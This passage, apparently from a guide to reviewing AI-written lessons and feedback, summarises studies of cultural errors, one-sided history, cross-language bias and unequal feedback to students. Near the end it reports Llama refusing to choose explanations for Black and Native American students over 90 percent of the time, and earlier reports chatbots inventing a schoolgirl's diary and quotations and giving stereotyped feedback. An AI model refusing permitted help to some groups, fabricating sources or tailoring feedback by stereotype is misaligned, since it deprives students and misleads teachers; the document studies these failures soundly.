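Gemini's stories had nearly twice as many cultural details as Llama's, each detail was about half as likely to be wrong, and readers found the stories more relatable. An editor who compared the models only on the first row would still choose Llama.

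Llama probably made fewer errors because its stories were about half as long as the other model's. Bhagat and colleagues suggest that it avoided errors by writing generic stories, but both models averaged 2.1 culture-specific items per sentence, so Llama's sentences were probably no more generic. Under either explanation, the share of items that are wrong is a fairer measure than the number of errors, because a model can't improve it just by writing less. That share still depends on another model, GPT-4.1, which picked out the culture-specific items.

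### How far to trust the 88 percent

Each of the 108 annotators read five stories made only for them, 540 in all, so every mark is one reader's opinion. Some opinions are open to challenge. In the earlier group discussions, a participant objected to a camel ride into the desert from the edge of Jodhpur, saying there was no desert there. Jodhpur is widely known as the gateway to the Thar Desert, so another reader might not have objected.

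In *JuICE* (2026), a similar project, a second native speaker agreed with 64 percent of the errors that a first had marked in texts about the United States, and with 87 percent in Bengali texts about Bangladesh. If agreement in India fell within the same range, counting only marks that a second speaker agreed with would lower the average from 5.42 to between about 3.5 and 4.7, which is still a lot.

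The instructions also encouraged readers to mark anything that stood out as weird or out of place, and said that clichés, unlikely scenarios and vague descriptions are "not necessarily errors." The 88 percent is therefore the share of stories in which a local reader would question something, which is higher than the share containing a false statement.

The study had no stories by human writers for comparison, so the results can't show whether a publisher would do better to hire a novelist than to use a model. Readers would also mark errors, perhaps many, in a story about a village in Manipur by a novelist from Delhi. The results are more reliable for comparing models or languages, because all the readers had the same instructions and the stories were in both English and the readers' own languages.

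### Did the models know better?

A model may get a cultural detail wrong because it lacks the knowledge or because it fails to use it. To find out which, Bhagat and colleagues turned the marked passages into a quiz. An OpenAI model wrote a question from each passage and the reader's comment, and 61 people checked, rewrote or discarded the questions. In one story, a wedding feast in the Odia tradition of eastern India included pakhala, a fermented rice dish. The quiz question was which of three Odia dishes people typically don't serve at wedding feasts.

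On average, the six models got 77 percent of the 568 English questions right and 60 percent of the 1,115 questions in Indian languages. The best evidence of a knowledge-use gap comes from testing each model on questions drawn from its own stories. On those questions, the English average was 76 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 78 percent, so in most cases a model could answer correctly about a point it had got wrong in a story.

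Lucky guesses explain little of this. About 43 percent of the English questions were true-or-false or multiple choice, but a model guessing at random would score only around 17 percent on the whole quiz.

The choice of questions is a bigger problem. The instructions to the question-writing model required that the answer "should make sense according to your knowledge." Facts missing from that model might therefore never have become questions, and other models may well lack the same facts. The checkers also dropped questions if they couldn't give a single clear answer to them. The 2,925 marks became 1,683 questions, which were probably easier than a fair sample of the errors would have been.

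Some of the questions don't test cultural knowledge. One reader objected to a story that treated a complex kolam, a South Indian floor drawing, as a sign that a woman was educated. The question based on this objection is which of two sentences about kolams is a cliché, and someone who had never heard of a kolam could answer it correctly.

The gap also explains less in Indian languages, where the models missed 40 percent of the questions. Aya answered only 36.5 percent of the questions on its own errors correctly there, so missing knowledge is the more likely cause of its errors.

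Other researchers have found gaps of very different sizes. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) tested 18 open models on myths from ten cultures. The models averaged 67 percent when choosing among ten answers but 26 percent when writing the answer themselves. People also find it easier to recognize a name than to recall it, so part of this gap may have nothing to do with culture.

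In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) asked models the same questions about the Igbo people of Nigeria in two forms. Llama 3.3 got 99 percent on the English multiple-choice version, but when the models had to answer in their own words, native speakers found that most models badly lacked cultural knowledge, even in English. This comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because the open answers also had to explain the cultural reasoning, and the 99 percent score suggests that the wrong options were easy to rule out.

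*MMA-ASIA* (2025) points to a much smaller gap between knowing facts and using them. It broke multi-step questions about Asian cultures into single facts. Claude answered every part correctly but still failed to combine the answers in 2.6 percent of cases, and Qwen did so in 10.7 percent. Failures to use knowledge are probably more common in stories than in quizzes, because a quiz question specifies what to work out, while a request for a wedding story doesn't indicate that the choice of rice dish matters.

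### What people in a culture would put first

A story can get every detail right and still be about things that matter little to the people in it. In *Cultural Authenticity*, MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in descriptions of nine countries. They first asked people in a survey which artifacts, practices or other attributes of their culture they considered most important, and sorted the answers into eleven topics. They then sent Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku 85 differently worded requests about each country, five times each, and recorded which topics came up.

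People's priorities varied widely by country. Food made up 14 percent of what French people mentioned and about 1 percent of what Indians mentioned. Communication, which includes language, accent and gesture, made up 14 percent in South Korea and under 1 percent in India. The models covered nearly every topic for every country. GPT-4o and Claude matched people's priorities less well the more a country differed culturally from the United States, but Gemini showed no such trend.

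The evenness comes partly from the method. An answer counted as covering food whether it spent one word or a page on it, so any long answer looked balanced. The questions also differed, since the researchers asked people what mattered most but gave the models everyday requests, such as travel questions. The topic labels are debatable too. Architecture and physical spaces came first in every country, at 45 percent on average, but one of the Indian answers under that heading named the Ram temple in Ayodhya, which many Hindus would consider religious.

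MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues also report that the three models made almost identical errors, with a correlation of about 0.97. They conclude that the models share a bias from their training and that switching models would hardly help. The correlation is weak support for this because the error for each topic is the model's share minus the people's share, and the people's share is the same for all three models. Models that gave every topic an equal share would therefore seem to make the same errors, even if they had nothing else in common.

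Marking the errors in a story doesn't show what its writer should have included, so it is worth asking each reader afterwards what they would have put in instead.

### Can a model judge do the marking?

The Indian study needed 108 people to read 540 stories, and paid each of them 1,000 rupees for two hours' work. A language model could judge the stories far more quickly and cheaply. *JuICE*, released in May 2026 by researchers at Google and at universities in South Korea and Indonesia, tests whether a model would find the same errors as people do.

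The researchers collected 1,050 stories, creative ideas and pieces of practical advice that three models wrote for the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. The texts were in English and in each country's main language. Two native speakers from a group of 44 independently marked the errors in each text. Two model judges, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, also marked errors. The native speakers then checked each other's marks and the models' marks, and an error stayed in the collection only if everyone who checked it agreed. That left 7,470 errors.

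The researchers then had other models search the texts for errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best. It found 55 percent of the confirmed errors (its recall), and 46 percent of the passages it flagged matched a confirmed error (its precision). The usual summary of the two is the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

On this measure, where 1 is perfect, Gemini scored 0.51 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.50. Claude Opus 4.7 raised fewer false alarms but found only 36 percent of the errors.

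Results depended heavily on the type of error. These are the ranges for the six best judges:

| Type of error | Example | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Plain language mistake | An Indonesian word for soybeans stands for soy milk | 36–72% |
| Wrong fact about the culture | A university offers a degree that it doesn't have | 38–69% |
| Too broad or too narrow | Indonesians expect modest dress only at religious sites | 28–47% |
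| Wrong associations | The scent of jasmine means peace in a Javanese setting, where it suggests a spirit | 25–55% |
| Missing context | A list of Indonesia's minority religions leaves out Catholicism and Confucianism | 19–31% |

Checking the facts one by one worked even less well. The researchers extracted the cultural claims from the texts and looked them up, which gave an F1 score of 0.20 with Wikipedia and 0.12 with Google Search. In 2,122 sentences, the search supported a claim in a passage that native speakers had rejected. One text correctly defined *han*, a Korean idea of collective grief and sorrow, but presented it as part of mourning at funerals, although the idea is much broader.

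The scores probably understate the judges' precision because the list of confirmed errors is incomplete. Some apparent false alarms may be real errors that both native speakers overlooked. When the native speakers checked the errors proposed by Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, they agreed with 84 to 93 percent of them, which is more than they agreed with each other. They may have accepted fluent explanations too readily, but the models are still useful as judges because people usually accept the errors they mark.

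The judges' main weakness is recall, which the main scores overstate for some of them because the list includes errors found by earlier Gemini and GPT models, and their successors are likely to find those errors again. No judge caught more than 48 percent of the errors that people had found. Uzor and colleagues report a similar split for Igbo, where model judges agreed with people about the quality of the language but not about whether the cultural content was right.

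Describing the error types to a judge model helps a little. Given definitions and examples, Gemma 4 found 39 percent of the errors instead of 34, and Gemini 3.1 Pro found about 12 percentage points more of the subtler cultural errors. Gemma's precision fell from 60 to 52 percent, but the descriptions are still worth adding if a person will check the marks and discard the wrong ones. Choosing a regional model doesn't seem to help. On Korean texts, the Korean model EXAONE 4.5 scored about half as high as Gemini.

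These model judges date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. For now, a publisher can reasonably use one as an extra check, with a person reviewing the errors it marks. But the publisher shouldn't assume a text is correct because the judge marked no errors, especially when the likely problem is an omission.

### When readers from one culture disagree

Some errors are hard for a model to judge because people in the culture also disagree about them. In *CuBEs*, Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji (2026) had five people in each of 12 countries assess 31 short texts, for example by deciding whether an AI's reply had relied on a stereotype. Model judges agreed most with the majority in countries where people agreed most with each other, such as Nigeria. A judge's low score may therefore reflect disagreement among readers as well as the model's lack of cultural knowledge. With only five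 people per country, one person changing their mind can also reverse the majority.

Annotators agree much more in some projects than in others. In *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), three local annotators decided whether each response was acceptable and respectful in their country. In Bangladesh and Singapore they agreed almost perfectly, with scores from 0.91 to 1.00, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Annotators who rated answers on Arab culture for *FanarGuard* (2025) agreed only moderately, at 0.63 to 0.66 on a different scale. Model judges built on Qwen reached 0.47 to 0.52 on that scale, a smaller shortfall when measured against the human annotators than against perfect agreement.

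Voting is a poor way to settle some disagreements. One participant in India objected to a wedding scene in which the groom pretends to renounce the world and leave for the holy city of Kashi, writing that this ritual, the Kashi Yatra, "is not a ritual in our culture." It is a familiar part of Tamil Brahmin weddings, though, so a reader from such a family might have found nothing wrong, and both readers would be right about their own weddings. A vote would only show which community had more readers on the panel. The editor can solve the problem by having the story name the family's community.

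*JuICE* keeps an objection only if the second reader shares it. This rule removes mistakes, but it can also remove a problem that only one of the two readers was in a position to notice. In one American story, a Black man who has spent years shouting over factory noise "didn't seem like the obvious choice for a tutor." A reader objected that this links race and manual work with being unfit to teach. The objection would have been dropped if the second reader had seen nothing wrong.

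The choice of readers within a culture also matters. Of the 14 Bangladeshi annotators, 13 were men, and 9 of the 10 Koreans were women. Most in both groups were under 25. They may be good judges of a story about student life in Dhaka or Seoul, but a story about a village grandmother needs at least one reader of her generation. When that reader and a student disagree, an editor should keep both comments and the reasons for them, which may show that customs have changed and that the story needs a date.

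## Checking whose viewpoint a lesson takes

Readers from a culture can catch a wrong dish or an implausible wedding, but a history lesson can mislead students without containing a single false sentence. Here are two short accounts of the same event:

> In 1830 Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, which let the president exchange land west of the Mississippi for Native land in the East. Most of the Cherokee moved west in 1838 and 1839, and about 4,000 died.

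> In 1791 the United States guaranteed the Cherokee their remaining land by treaty. A petition against removal had more than 15,000 Cherokee signatures. In 1838 soldiers drove families from their homes, held them in camps and sent them west.

Both accounts are accurate, but a student who read only the first might think of removal as a land deal followed by a hard journey. The first account starts with the Act, so it leaves out the earlier guarantee. It describes the Cherokee as having "moved," which makes the removal sound voluntary, and it includes no objections. It also uses the government's word "exchange," taken from the Act.

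### A checking procedure

A reviewer can look for these choices one at a time:

1. Find the earliest date in the lesson. Ask what happened shortly before it that would change who seems to have started the trouble.
2. List everyone who does something. Note who has a personal name and who appears only as part of a group.
3. List the sources students will read and who wrote them. "Primary documents" doesn't count until the lesson names one.
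4. Underline the verbs. Words like "moved" and "was relocated" can hide who used force.
5. Write down what a well-informed person from each group would say is missing. Then, if possible, ask one.

No starting date is neutral, since someone can always go further back. The reviewer can try a second date, and if the story changes, the lesson should explain why it begins where it does. The last step, looking for omissions, is the hardest because the missing material isn't in the text for the reviewer to mark.

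### The lessons on the Indian Removal Act

In spring 2023, Clark and van Kessel asked ChatGPT, Bing (now Copilot) and Bard (now Gemini) to "create a high school lesson plan about the Indian Removal Act" (*I, for One, Welcome Our New Computer Overlords*, 2024). They scored each plan on five criteria from a critique of how American civics standards treat Indigenous peoples. A score of 1 meant the content was absent or too vague to count, and a 3 meant it was acceptable.

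| Criterion | ChatGPT | Bard | Bing | Bing, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizes Indigenous sovereignty, government or rights | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Treats Indigenous nations as existing today | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Covers resistance and survival, not only the tragedy | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Mentions that removal is a continuing problem | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Names specific nations | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

No chatbot's first plan clearly treated the nations as existing today. Bing's plan received full marks after one follow-up request for something on what the Act means for "contemporary Indigenous nations."

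That revised plan still has problems under the five-step check. Its earliest date is 1830, so students have no earlier treaty to compare with the Act. Andrew Jackson is the only person it names, while the Cherokee, Choctaw and Seminole appear as nations. The plan connects removal with "white settlement and agriculture" but doesn't mention slavery, although enslaved people later grew cotton on much of the land and Cherokee slaveholders took enslaved people west with them. It recommends speeches, letters and petitions without naming any. Its references include Wikipedia, Britannica and the Smithsonian, but nothing published by the governments of the removed nations.

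The wording is also a problem. Students discuss the "benefits or challenges of staying or moving to a new territory," as if the Cherokee had been free to choose. Clark and van Kessel noticed another case, a question about how the lesson helps "us respect and appreciate" Indigenous nations, where "us" excludes a Choctaw student in the class.

In one of the final assignments, students imagine belonging to an affected group and write a letter to another group. They could first read a real letter, such as the farewell to the American people that George Harkins, a Choctaw leader, published in 1832.

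Two researchers, who both describe themselves as white, judged the plans and settled differences in their scores by discussion. Anyone can easily check some of the criteria, such as whether the plan names specific nations, but others depend on a position, such as that removal is a continuing problem. A teacher who disputes that position can still use the other criteria. Companies have since replaced all three products, so the scores don't describe current ones, but the Bing plan is still a good exercise for reviewers because it passed the researchers' test.

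### How much models know about each region's past

A model with little information about a society is unlikely to offer a second starting date or a second set of actors. Hauser, Kondor and colleagues tested this knowledge in *Large Language Models' Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)* using Seshat, a databank on more than 600 past societies. Most of its records fall between 4000 BCE and 1850 CE. A typical question is whether a society had writing in a given period. The possible answers are "present," "absent," "inferred present" and "inferred absent," where "inferred" means that historians have only indirect evidence.

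Because "present" is the right answer nearly half the time, the researchers used balanced accuracy. They calculated the share of correct answers separately for each of the four categories and averaged the four shares. Random guessing would score 25 percent. These are the August 2024 results for four of the eight regions, including the two weakest, Sub-Saharan Africa and Oceania:

| Region | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
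|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America | 49.2% | 49.4% | 43.3% | 39.2% |
| Europe | 44.4% | 43.4% | 41.0% | 37.9% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 42.6% | 40.8% | 35.8% | 34.9% |
| Oceania | 38.0% | 40.5% | 37.3% | 32.8% |

All four models did worse on Sub-Saharan Africa than on Europe, by between 1.8 and 5.2 percentage points. That gap is small compared with how far every model fell short of a perfect score. The African questions also cover only two areas, the coast of Ghana and the inland delta of the Niger, so they don't test what a model knows about Ethiopia, Kongo or the Swahili coast. The databank relies mostly on scholarship in English, so it may miss knowledge recorded in other languages.

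In a Complexity Science Hub announcement, Hauser looked forward to testing newer models, but no newer Seshat scores appear to be public. Results from other recent tests are mixed, and the difficulty of the questions can affect scores as much as the region they cover. *ListQA* (2026), a test of general facts, found the lowest scores on African and Asian content in every model family. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), however, a small model called Velvet answered 66 percent of questions about Africa correctly and 59 percent of those about Europe.

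*Lost in Historical Time?* (Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence from a school subject. It tested eight models on the history papers of Poland's school-leaving exam. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored above 96 percent, compared with an average of 44 percent for students who sat the exam. Those two models did about equally well on Polish and world history, but the other six scored 2.3 to 10.8 points lower on the Polish questions. Regional gaps in factual knowledge may therefore be closing in the strongest models, at least for a country as well documented as Poland.

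The models' essays could score highly even when they failed to challenge a thesis they should have disputed. On some topics where the examiners expected students to argue against the thesis, GPT-5.4 failed to do so in two-thirds of its attempts. Essays that argued the wrong way still averaged 14.68 points out of 15, compared with 14.69 for the others. A teacher who asks for a lesson on "how the railways benefited India" might likewise get a polished case for the benefits.

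### Missing archives and lost voices

Historians who use chatbots in their work have described failures that these tests don't cover. They chose their own examples, so their accounts can't show how often such failures happen.

Lorna Waddington, who teaches the history of genocide and political violence at the University of Leeds, compares training data to an archive. People decided what to record, and later what to digitize and in which languages, and a model trained on the results has the same gaps. In *The Presence of Absence* (Waddington, 2026), she describes asking four leading models in June 2025 to explain effective forest management. All four gave organized answers that left out Indigenous methods, though mainstream research describes them at length. A newer model did the same in March 2026. The models supplied the missing material as soon as she pointed out the gap, so they had the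 information but hadn't used it.

When Waddington pressed for a reason, one model's reply was that it had "defaulted to a conventional Western forestry framework." She warns that a model's account of its own failures is no more reliable than its other answers. It matters more for teachers that she had to know about Indigenous forestry before she could ask about it. A student who didn't know about it would have seen four answers that looked complete and agreed with each other.

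Jesús Sanjurjo, a historian of slavery, reports a similar problem with a different task in *The Machine's Silences* (2026). He used a model to read the records of a nineteenth-century prison in Havana. The model's typical error was to leave something out, such as the short line recording a prisoner's death. Such a line may be among the few remaining traces of people whom the authorities recorded mainly to control them.

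A model can also invent a person when it lacks information. Jordan Sand, a historian of Japan at Georgetown University, teaches with the 1944 diary of a 16-year-old schoolgirl, Setsuko, which isn't available online. In *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine* (Sand, 2026), he recounts asking three chatbots what she wrote about Saipan, the Pacific island that American forces had just captured. DeepSeek replied that it knew of no such records. ChatGPT made up quotations. Gemini described her as a typist on the island who watched the American ships arrive and went from "pride and duty" to "profound disillusionment."

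The real Setsuko was in the Japanese countryside and had read a newspaper story, based on American reporting, about civilians on Saipan who killed themselves. She wrote that she hoped to be no weaker than the women among them. Sand uses the entry to ask how she got her information and what shaped her reaction. The invented diary ruins that lesson because it makes her an eyewitness and replaces a girl's enthusiasm for sacrifice with disillusionment, which students probably find easier to accept.

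Three chatbots' answers to a question about one unpublished diary are very little evidence. *Chronologic* (2026) offers a broader test by asking models to write as, for example, "an Indian historian in the 1920s" and checking the accuracy, social perspective and style of what they write. In the meantime, a teacher should treat any historical quotation from a chatbot as invented until someone finds the original.

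### Asking about one dispute in several languages

Classes in Madrid and Rabat may ask the same model who owns Ceuta, a Spanish city on the African coast that Morocco claims. In an example from *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (Li, Haider and Callison-Burch, 2023), a model answered "Spain" in Spanish and English but "Morocco" in Arabic. The researchers built BorderLines, a benchmark of questions about 251 disputed territories, written in English and the claimants' languages, 49 languages in all. To keep translation from biasing the questions, they translated one sentence pattern into each language and inserted the place names separately.

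For territories that one country controls, they measured the effect of language like this:

bias = (C − N) ÷ N

C is how often the model names the controlling country when asked in that country's language, and N is how often it does so in the other claimants' languages. If a model names the controller 80 percent of the time in the controller's language and 50 percent in the others, the bias is 0.6. A bias of 0 means the language makes no difference. The researchers also compared answers between languages directly, and the largest GPT-3 model's answers matched in 63 percent of comparisons, compared with about 44 percent expected from guessing.

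That model is long out of use, but the language of a question still affects newer models' answers. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Same question, different history*, asked eleven models about 21 disputed inventions and discoveries in twelve languages. When asked in Russian about the radio, the models mentioned Alexander Popov, whom Russia honors as its inventor, in 85 percent of answers, compared with about half in other languages. Bi Sheng, the Chinese pioneer of movable type, appeared 19 percentage points more often when the question was in Chinese. Alexander Graham Bell and the Wright brothers appeared in at least 98 percent of answers in every language. A class that asks in English will therefore usually read about the famous claimant but may miss the rival.

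Only 4.6 percent of answers presented one inventor as settled fact. Students would probably get such answers more often, because many of the questions named two claimants ("Who invented X, A or B?") and so hinted at a dispute, which a student's question usually doesn't do.

The largest comparison, *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026), concerns the war in Ukraine. Chupilkin had GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rate their agreement with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements in 112 languages. He then subtracted the average rating for the pro-Ukrainian statements from the average for the pro-Russian ones, giving a score from −100 to 100, where negative scores are pro-Ukrainian. The score was negative in every language, but its size varied: −70 in Ukrainian, −54 in Swedish, −45 in Russian, −43 in Mandarin and −27 in Sango,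 a language of the Central African Republic. Countries whose languages had less pro-Ukrainian scores tended to have more favorable public opinion of Russia, with a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries.

Chupilkin suggests that propaganda from both sides may have entered the training text, though he didn't trace any. Weak language skills could also explain some scores. A model that handles Sango poorly might rate everything near the middle, which would pull the score toward zero and look like sympathy for Russia. The Central African Republic had the most Russia-leaning score of any country, −38. If that is the average of its two official languages, French must have scored about −49, close to the typical country's score, and Sango accounts for the whole difference. But weak language skills can't explain the gap between Swedish and Russian or Mandarin, since models have plenty of training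 text in all three.

Some models answer much more consistently across languages than others. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested models on questions from Swiss popular votes in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9 percent of the votes, while Mistral did so on only half.

Consistency across languages is a poor goal for a lesson on a dispute. A model can say in every language that a disputed territory belongs to Spain without ever explaining why Morocco disagrees. Creanga (2026), in *The Rashomon Wikipedia*, found that models given ordinary prompts about three contested events in Romanian history described a consensus that doesn't exist. When the instructions told them to keep the disagreement and attribute each view, they scored almost perfectly on neutrality. A teacher can check for a one-sided answer by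 asking the same question in each party's language, translating the answers and looking for anything that appears in only one.

### Comparing a model's opinions with a country's

Researchers also use opinion surveys to find out whose views a model reflects. They give the model questions that people in many countries have already answered, then see which country's answers are closest to the model's. They may then tell the model to answer as someone from a particular country and check whether its answers become more like that country's.

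In *Teachers' Perceived Benefits and Risks of AI Across Fifty-Five Countries*, Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2026) analyzed the answers of 278,383 teachers to the OECD's 2024 survey. The teachers rated their agreement with five possible benefits and five risks of AI in education, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). Teachers in Vietnam and Kazakhstan saw large benefits and small risks. Those in France and most Nordic countries doubted the benefits and worried about the risks, while those in the United States and Australia rated both fairly high.

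The researchers gave the same questions to models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and varied how much each model reasoned before answering. When told only to answer as a teacher, the models tended to rate both benefits and risks very high, which no country's teachers did. Their benefit scores were near or above those of teachers in the most enthusiastic country.

Naming a country helped little. Gemini 3 Flash with less reasoning improved most, but its average distance from teachers' benefit scores, which fell from 0.82 to 0.70 points, was still the largest of any model. Yet it ranked the countries well, with a correlation of 0.71 with the real order. Claude 4.5 Haiku with more reasoning got worse, and its distance rose from 0.33 to 0.38 points. A teacher trainer who asks a chatbot what Danish teachers think of AI may learn that they are warier than Vietnamese teachers, but shouldn't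 trust it on how wary they are. Some of the distance may also exist because the teachers answered in 2023 and 2024 and may have changed their minds since.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found that small changes in a question's format change a model's answers, which is a more basic objection to such surveys. If listing "disagree" before "agree" can change the result, the result is weak evidence that the model shares any particular country's outlook.

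Tao and colleagues partly address this problem. Their results hardly changed when they asked the questions separately instead of together, and ten repeated runs gave nearly the same answers. Describing the teacher more precisely moved most scores by less than 0.1 points, far less than the gaps in perceived benefits. But they don't report reversing the answer options, so their results may still depend on the order of those options. Chupilkin guards against another problem by pairing opposed statements, so that a model that agrees with everything scores zero instead of seeming to favor one side.

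A model whose stated opinions change with the format of a question may also change the slant of a lesson when the request is worded differently. This inconsistency defeats claims like "this model thinks like a Swede," but it is also a reason to check lessons more. A publisher would learn more by requesting the same lesson in several wordings and comparing the finished texts than by giving the model a questionnaire.

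### When both sides belong in the lesson

These measurements can't show how much space each side deserves. A score of zero on Chupilkin's scale would mean agreeing equally that Russia was justified in using force to keep Ukraine out of NATO and that Ukraine was justified in seeking to join. Equal agreement with both claims is also a political position, and it isn't obviously neutral.

It helps to separate the settled facts in a topic from the questions still open to debate. In the Falklands lesson described earlier, the 1982 landing is a settled fact, but students should hear both countries' claims to the islands, because choosing between them depends on how one weighs history, law and the wishes of the islanders. It is also settled that the United States forced the Cherokee west. Students can read Jackson's defense of the policy to learn how he justified it, without the class treating the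 use of force as a matter of opinion. The class can debate what the country owes the Cherokee Nation today.

Lessons on climate change can easily mix factual and political questions. Clark and van Kessel asked the same three chatbots for lessons on the topic, and Bing's got full marks at the first attempt. Bard's lesson had students discuss both human and natural causes, and the researchers worried that this could reintroduce climate denial. Natural causes belong in a science lesson because they explain past changes in climate, but the lesson has to make clear that human activity is the main cause of the current warming. The researchers also marked ChatGPT's lesson down for emphasizing recycling and public transport over the role of companies and governments. That criticism concerns who should act, which is a political question, and a class can reasonably hear several views on it.

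Comparing a model's answers in different languages gives a teacher a rough idea of whether a question is settled or disputed. *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (2025) found that answers in different languages agreed almost perfectly on the Holocaust in Romania, but Hungarian answers often differed from the rest on a statement about demography. Propaganda can make a settled fact look disputed in one language. Agreement can also mislead, as Waddington's four models agreed with each other while leaving out the same people.

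## Checking whether students of different backgrounds are taught differently

A reviewer can judge a lesson on the Cherokee by reading it on its own. To check whether a model teaches students differently, the reviewer has to compare its comments on their work, such as the comments Hannah Miller and Fatuma Abdi got for the same paragraph.

### How a paired test works

In a paired test, the tester sends a model two requests that differ only in one fact about the student, then compares the difficulty, depth and tone of the replies.

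Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026), in *Marked Pedagogies*, had four models comment on the same 600 eighth-grade essays as an English teacher would. One version of the request gave no information about the student, and others added one sentence, such as "The student is Hispanic / Latino." When that sentence described the student as an English language learner, the comments used words like "spelling" and "tense" more often and words like "evidence" and "reasoning" less often. Comments for Black students had more praise ("great," "powerful") and less criticism ("unclear") than comments for white students. Comments for girls were warmer ("I love your confidence in expressing your opinion!"), while comments for boys included more requests for evidence.

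A profile should use only facts the tool would see in real use, such as a name at the top of the page or a designation from school records. A version without any of these facts helps show whether the model demanded more of one student or less of the other. Several names per group are better than one, since a name can suggest age and social class as well as ethnicity. The tester should also send an identical request twice, because models vary their wording from run to run. A difference between the responses for Hannah and Fatuma means little if two responses for Hannah differ just as much.

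Conversations with a tutor are harder to compare because the student's replies vary too. *EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026) had a language model play the student with the same instructions every time, and told only the tutor about the student's background, for example that the student was an immigrant. A model judge then checked each of the tutor's turns for whether it found the student's mistake, gave away the answer, broke the problem into steps, suggested something to do next, and corrected errors without discouragement or false praise. Across five tutors, first language and immigration made more difference than gender or family income. More capable tutors weren't fairer, and the smallest model was the most consistent.

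### Telling a pattern from luck

Suppose a school runs each of 20 essays through its feedback tool twice, once with each name. A teacher who can't see the names then picks the more demanding comments in each pair. If the name made no difference, the teacher would pick the comments given to Hannah about 10 times. A split of 15 to 5 or wider, in either direction, would happen only 4 percent of the time, so a split that wide is fair evidence that the name made a difference.

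The same split is weaker evidence if the school tests ten facts instead of one. With the usual 5 percent threshold, ten independent tests of a model that treats the groups the same have a 40 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the ten results has to reach 0.5 percent, which requires a split of at least 17 to 3.

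Bonferroni is very strict when there are hundreds of tests, so large audits often use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It starts from each test's p-value, the chance of a gap at least that large if the fact made no difference. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

p-value ≤ 0.05 × its position in the list ÷ the number of tests

Every result up to that position counts as significant. On average, no more than about 5 percent of the differences reported this way should be false alarms.

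### Choosing explanations for 27 kinds of student

In *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024) tested nine models, but only GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B did every task. Each request described the student with one of 27 labels for race, sex, disability, religion, national origin or income. In the ranking task, the model chose among three or five ready-made explanations that ranged from easy to hard. In the generation task, the model wrote its own explanation, and the researchers used the length of the explanation's words and sentences to estimate the US school grade needed to read it.

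In the generation task, the three main models wrote simpler explanations for low-income students and disabled students. Differences by race and sex were smaller and less consistent. Gemini and Llama wrote more complex text for female students than for male students, contrary to the usual stereotype.

The ranking task gave different results. GPT-4o chose harder news articles for physically disabled and neurodivergent students than for others, although it wrote simpler explanations for disabled students. Gemini and Llama went against the stereotypes for every kind of label. These choices are hard to interpret because many of the models also picked surprisingly easy texts for a student labeled "expert." The generation task seems more trustworthy, since its explanations were at about grade level 7 for a child, 13 for a college student and 20 for an expert.

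Comparing reading levels also fails to detect some of the worst cases. When explaining exchange rates, GPT-4o gave a low-income student an example about trading apples for oranges, but assumed that a high-income student might know about international business. The models often answered the Hispanic student in Spanish, though the request was in English. Llama refused to choose any explanation in more than 90 percent of cases for Black and Native American students, and in under 20 percent for every other group. The refusals may be an attempt to avoid stereotyping, but they leave the student without an explanation.

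### What the two bias scores measure

To compare groups, Weissburg and colleagues first convert each group's average level into a standard score, Z:

Z = (the group's average − the mean of all the groups' averages) ÷ the standard deviation of those averages

They do this separately for each set of related labels, such as the income levels. Two scores then summarize the set:

Mean Absolute Bias (MAB) = the average of the Z scores, ignoring minus signs

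Maximum Difference Bias (MDB) = the highest Z − the lowest Z

Here is an invented example:

| Set | Student | Average grade level | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Low | 8.0 | −1.22 |
| Income | Middle | 10.0 | 0 |
| Income | High | 12.0 | 1.22 |
| Sex | Female | 9.9 | −1 |
| Sex | Male | 10.1 | 1 |

The income averages have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1.63, so the low-income student's Z is (8 − 10) ÷ 1.63, or −1.22. The MAB for income is (1.22 + 0 + 1.22) ÷ 3 = 0.82, and the MDB is 1.22 + 1.22, or 2.45 using unrounded Z values. For sex, the standard deviation is only 0.1, the MAB is (1 + 1) ÷ 2 = 1, and the MDB is 1 + 1 = 2.

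The model gets a higher bias score on MAB for sex, where the gap is a fifth of a grade, than for income, where it is four grades. This happens because MAB divides by the groups' own standard deviation, which removes the size of the gap. Unless the groups are exactly equal, the published formula gives any two groups an MAB of 1 and an MDB of 2, and any three groups an MAB between 0.82 and 0.94.

Weissburg and colleagues report the highest MAB for income and the lowest for race and sex. If they applied the formula as published, that ranking depends partly on how many groups each category has. Anyone who uses these scores should report the raw grade levels alongside them.

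### Indian and American students

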